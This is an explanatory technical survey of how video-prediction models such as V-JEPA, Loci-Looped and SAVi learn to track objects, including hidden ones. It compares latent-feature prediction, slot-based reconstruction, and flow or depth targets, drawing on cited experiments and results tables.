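If textures and camera motion dominate a pixel loss, one remedy is to change what the model predicts. Latent prediction models predict learned features of the missing video instead of its pixels. Slot models can keep the pixel loss, but they must build each predicted frame from separate objects.

### How a learned target can leave out texture

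Suppose wind is moving the leaves of a tree. No model can predict where every leaf will be in the next frame, so a pixel predictor always has some error there. In latent prediction, the target is a set of features computed by the network's own encoder. If those features describe a tree in the wind without the position of each leaf, those positions add no error.

V-JEPA can discard details such as a leaf's exact position only indirectly, because the stop-gradient keeps training from adjusting the target. Training updates the encoder only through its features for the visible part of the clip, and a leaf's exact position in that part does little to help predict other features. The encoder can therefore lose such details, and the target encoder, which is a slow average of it, then loses them too. In principle the same process could remove a small ball, but the V-JEPA 2 encoder kept visible balls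 with a radius of only 4 pixels.

Models that predict features or objects do not always discard unpredictable details. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, 2026) gives the example of a traffic light. A model may be unable to predict the light's colour, but the colour helps predict whether the cars will stop. In Levy's controlled experiments, unpredictable features could become better represented when they helped predict other features.

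V-JEPA uses a stop-gradient and a slow-moving target to keep its features from collapsing to a constant output. Developers also prevent collapse with losses that push the features of different examples apart or force each feature to vary. *LeJEPA* (2025) compares designing these safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole, partly because a network can satisfy some of them while its features are still degenerate. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) reports that a frozen teacher network is enough to supply the targets. A frozen target can't lose detail to become easier to predict, but it also fixes in advance which details the predictor has to learn.

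### When theory favours features over pixels

V-JEPA belongs to a family called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, worked out how training proceeds in a simplified linear version with an encoder of $L$ layers. For each feature of the input, let $\sigma^2$ be its variance, $\lambda$ its covariance with the target, and $\rho=\lambda/\sigma^2$ its regression coefficient, which is high when the feature predicts the target reliably. If $w$ is how strongly the encoder represents the feature, then during training

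$$\text{latent prediction:}\quad \dot w=\lambda w^3\big(w^{-1/L}-1/\rho\big)$$

$$\text{pixel prediction:}\quad \dot w=\lambda w^3\big(w^{-1-1/L}-1/\rho\big)$$

The first equation also shows why training need not collapse. If $w$ is 0 it stays there, so the collapsed state is possible. But when $w$ is small and positive, the bracket is positive, and $w$ grows until it reaches $\rho^L$ for latent prediction or $\rho^{L/(L+1)}$ for pixel prediction.

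With five layers, latent prediction almost discards a noisy feature ($\rho=0.5$), which ends up with a strength of 0.03, compared with 0.59 for a reliable feature ($\rho=0.9$). Under pixel prediction the strengths are 0.56 and 0.92, so the noisy feature keeps more than half the strength of the reliable one. The two models can also learn features in a different order. When Littwin and colleagues gave the features with the highest covariance the lowest regression coefficients, the pixel predictor learned these features first and the latent predictor learned them last.

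They also applied the theory to next-frame prediction, with video made of fixed pictures that vary in brightness. For a picture with total squared brightness $\lVert v\rVert^2$, correlation $\gamma$ from one frame to the next and noise $\sigma_n^2$,

$$\lambda=\gamma\lVert v\rVert^2,\qquad \rho=\frac{\gamma\lVert v\rVert^2}{\sigma_n^2+\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

A small object has a low $\lVert v\rVert^2$ and therefore a low $\lambda$, which slows learning under both objectives. Latent prediction can help it overtake a large, noisy texture, because the texture has a low $\rho$. But a large background that never changes has a high $\lambda$ and a $\rho$ of 1, both higher than the small object's. The model also leaves out motion across the picture, so it does little to explain how a network would follow a rolling ball.

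Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, reach a related result for linear models of still data. Their latent method trains a model to produce the same features for two altered versions of an input. The alterations should vary whatever is irrelevant, such as the background, so that the model learns to ignore it. When there is only one important feature, the alterations can be chosen less carefully for reconstruction than for the latent method if the irrelevant features have lower variance than the important one. The reverse is true if they have higher variance. More data can make up for badly chosen alterations in supervised learning, but not in either of these methods.

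Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks on corrupted photographs. As the corruption went from mild to severe, a masked autoencoder lost an average of 25.1% of its accuracy, compared with 10.5% and 12.4% for two latent methods. These results favour latent prediction for a ball in front of waving trees. In a still room, the background is irrelevant to tracking the ball but identical in every frame, so comparing frames does not train the model to ignore it.

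### A still background as a shortcut

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) tests this problem with videos of a single moving dot. Each video had 17 frames of 28 by 28 pixels, and the models received the first frame and the dot's displacement at every step. The background was random noise or a photograph. In some videos the background changed every frame, and in others it stayed fixed but differed from video to video. After the models had trained on a million videos, a linear probe had to recover the dot's position from their representations.

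When the background changed in every frame, the latent models located the dot well, even without retuning for the noise. Reconstruction did much worse until Sobal and colleagues retuned it. When the background was fixed, the latent models failed, while reconstruction worked well except at the highest noise levels.

The loss explains how this can happen. Let the encoder $g$ copy the background noise $s$ from each frame $o_t$ and ignore the dot, and let the predictor $f$ return its input unchanged. Then

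$$\lVert f(g(o_t))-g(o_{t+1})\rVert^2=\lVert s-s\rVert^2=0$$

The safeguards against collapse don't prevent this, because they only require features to differ between clips, and each clip has its own background.

In another experiment, each video contained three dots and no noise. One dot moved as the commands specified, one moved unpredictably and one stayed still. The table gives the error in each dot's position, in a square with sides of length 1. VICReg and SimCLR are two ways of preventing collapse.

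| Method | Commanded dot | Unpredictable dot | Still dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent prediction, VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| Latent prediction, SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

Both latent models learned to represent the still dot but largely failed to represent the commanded one, although their inputs contained all the information needed to predict it. With VICReg, the commanded dot's position was harder to decode from the trained network than from an untrained one.

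Sobal and colleagues speculate that a model trained on dashboard videos might likewise learn the clouds instead of the traffic. They suggest using frame differences or image flow as input, or a hierarchy with separate levels for slow and fast features. But they tested only small networks on toy videos, and V-JEPA uses a different safeguard. V-JEPA's tube masks also hide the same area in every frame, so the model can't copy hidden background from another frame, though it can still extend the visible surroundings into the hidden area.

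### V-JEPA on impossible events

The best-known evidence that latent prediction teaches more than backgrounds comes from *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025). In violation-of-expectation tests, V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAE-v2, which predicts pixels, scored only slightly better than untrained networks, as did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were given both videos and prompted to pick the impossible one.

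For each concept, Garrido and colleagues compared five trained copies of a smaller V-JEPA with 20 untrained networks. The table lists the concepts on which training made a statistically significant difference.

| Concept | Benchmark | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Object permanence | InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Object permanence | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
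| Continuity | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Continuity | GRASP | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Shape constancy | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Support | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

Garrido and colleagues found no significant gain for V-JEPA on colour constancy, solidity or collisions in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel. V-JEPA therefore did better on events involving one object than on interactions between objects. They suggest that interactions may be too rare in the training videos, which agrees with the loss-share account. They also point to the low frame rate, the short clips of three to four seconds and the model's inability to act.

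The choice of mask mattered less than expected. Replacing large masked blocks with random masking lowered accuracy by about 5 points on IntPhys and about 20 points on video classification. Also hiding the last quarter of each clip, which makes training more like the test, seemed to make the model slightly worse.

The source of the training videos mattered more. A model trained only on Something-Something V2, whose clips focus on motion, scored almost at chance. Instructional videos gave the best results, and a model trained on only 128 hours of them scored over 70% on every IntPhys concept. Training repeated those hours many times, though, because every version processed the equivalent of 30 years of video. A model with 115 million parameters still scored over 85%.

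The comparison with VideoMAE-v2 does not isolate the effect of predicting features because, as Garrido and colleagues acknowledge, the two models also differ in training data and masking. Average pixel error also includes every mistake about texture, so it may hide information that a pixel predictor contains. VideoMAE outperforms V-JEPA on IntPhys 2 when an attention probe is used, which supports that possibility.

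Later experiments weaken the case that the 98% reflects general object permanence. V-JEPA scored close to chance on IntPhys 2. Its successor quickly lost track of hidden moving balls in Xie and Alanwar's tests, and its prediction error in Hristov and colleagues' falling-sphere test did not depend on whether the event was possible. Garrido and colleagues' claim that physical understanding emerges from latent prediction is therefore too broad. Their results do show that training on natural video makes the prediction error sensitive to some physical violations in simple scenes.

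### Giving each object a slot

Slot models change where a network keeps its information. They divide its internal state into a fixed number of slots, each with the same weights, and training encourages each slot to describe one object. To draw a frame, the decoder produces a picture $R_k(p)$ and a score $M_k(p)$ for each slot $k$ at every pixel $p$. The slots then compete for the pixel:

$$\hat I(p)=\sum_k m_k(p)R_k(p),\qquad m_k(p)=\frac{e^{M_k(p)}}{\sum_j e^{M_j(p)}}$$

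The shares $m_k$ add up to 1, so one slot's share of a pixel can grow only if another's shrinks. One of the layers represents the background. If a slot has too little capacity to describe the whole scene, dividing the picture by objects can lower the error efficiently, because the parts of an object usually move together.

Competition for pixels doesn't preserve a hidden object, since its slot wins no pixels and the current frame contains nothing with which to update it. Loci-Looped, the slot model by Traub and colleagues, handles this with a gate that chooses between observation and prediction. At each frame, the model does the following:

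1. An encoder compares the new frame with the model's prediction and gives each slot an observed state $\tilde S$, which describes the object's appearance and position.
2. The gate combines this with the state $\hat S$ that the slot predicted earlier: $S=\alpha\tilde S+(1-\alpha)\hat S$. If $\alpha$ is zero, the slot ignores the frame.
3. A recurrent network predicts each slot's next state, and attention between slots models how objects affect one another.
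4. The decoder draws the next frame, and training compares it with the real one.

The gate also receives an estimate of how much of the object is hidden. Suppose the scores at one pixel are 4 for a sofa, 2 for a ball and 0 for the background. The ball's share is only 0.12, so the model draws the sofa. Without the sofa, it would be 0.88. By comparing the two shares over the whole picture, the model can estimate that the ball is still there but covered.

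A small penalty on opening the gate makes the model rely on predictions even when an object is visible. During testing, the slots relied on prediction for 91.1% of updates for visible objects and 99.2% for hidden ones. In training, the model therefore has to predict an object without seeing it far more often than the videos hide one. In the formula for how much a forgotten ball adds to the loss, this raises both how often the event happens and how long the error lasts.

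Traub and colleagues trained Loci-Looped on 1,000 rendered videos of solid objects crossing a scene at constant speed. In the 35 test videos, one or two objects passed behind a large screen and stayed hidden for about ten frames. Loci-Looped was still tracking 96.6% of these objects when they left the scene, compared with 7.1% for the slot model G-SWM and 3.2% for SAVi, another slot model. Without the gate, Loci-Looped tracked only 7.4%. With a fixed rule that closed the gate in proportion to how much of the object was hidden, it tracked 43.6%, so learning when to trust the prediction mattered too.

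In 11 further videos, an object went behind the screen and never came out. The model's error rose when the object failed to appear, though only just significantly ($p=0.047$), and rose clearly when the screen fell and revealed nothing. Until then, the model tended to represent the object as still behind the screen, although objects never stayed there in the training videos. The test counted only slots that had tracked their objects well, so it doesn't measure how often the model tracks successfully.

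Loci-Looped learned object permanence with a loss on pixels, so a reconstruction loss doesn't prevent a model from learning it. But it helped considerably that the videos often hid objects, that the objects moved in straight lines, and that Traub and colleagues gave the model a picture of the empty background. They had not tested it on natural video, and they note that it can't represent several possible futures. If a hidden object might turn left or right, the model can represent only one state.

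An earlier model, PLATO (Piloto and colleagues, 2022), also learned several physical concepts by predicting frames object by object. Traub and colleagues point out that it was given the true outline of every object, so it did not have to find or follow them itself. PLATO's results are therefore evidence that a network can learn how objects behave once they have been separated for it, but not that it can learn to separate them from video prediction alone.

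### Image flow and depth as targets

Slots can divide a picture in the wrong places when a scene has complicated textures. For example, two slots can reproduce a half-red, half-white ball perfectly by storing one plain colour each, while a single slot has to store the pattern. Reconstructing colour can therefore favour splitting the ball in two, or using slots for patches of carpet.

Kipf and colleagues (2022) developed SAVi and trained it to predict optical flow in realistic-looking synthetic scenes. If a ball slides without turning, both halves have the same flow, so one slot with a single motion can describe them. SAVi can also start from hints about where the objects are in the first frame, which help determine what counts as one object.

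Flow can't separate things that move together or stay still. If the camera is fixed, a parked car and the road under it both have zero flow. SAVi++ (Elsayed and colleagues, 2022) therefore predicts depth, which usually changes at the edge of the car whether or not the car moves. For real driving videos, the depth came from laser sensors, which cover only some of the pixels.

Both targets remove colour patterns from the loss and can help a model find objects. But they describe only visible surfaces, so they do little to train it to keep track of hidden objects.

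### Which problems remain on natural video

| Remedy | What it assumes | What it costs | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent prediction (V-JEPA) | Unpredictable details matter little | Protection against collapse | A preference for slow features, and weak memory of hidden moving objects |
| Supplied outlines (PLATO) | Someone can outline every object | Labels for each frame | Finding objects without help |
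| Gated slots (Loci-Looped) | A few solid objects and a known background | Separate processing for each slot | Cluttered scenes and uncertain motion |
| Flow target (SAVi) | Objects move differently from their surroundings | Flow measurements | Still objects, and memory of hidden ones |
| Depth target (SAVi++) | Objects differ in depth from what is around them | Depth measurements | Flat objects, and memory of hidden ones |

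Other remedies keep the model's design mostly unchanged and give objects or motion more weight in training. Examples include the separate loss on the ball in Pong, VideoJAM's flow prediction, masks over closed containers, and fine-tuning on scenes of hidden objects. These can be easier to add to a large model, but the developer has to know in advance what the ordinary loss underweights.

Results from two 2026 systems suggest that finding an object and remembering it need separate solutions. HERA added a memory of old features to V-JEPA 2, but this barely improved the model. iSEE, which has a separate module for the positions of hidden objects, nearly matched a tracker trained with labels, but only while the camera was still. Natural video usually combines moving cameras, textured backgrounds, and objects that can change course while hidden. None of these models has been shown to handle all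 three without labels.
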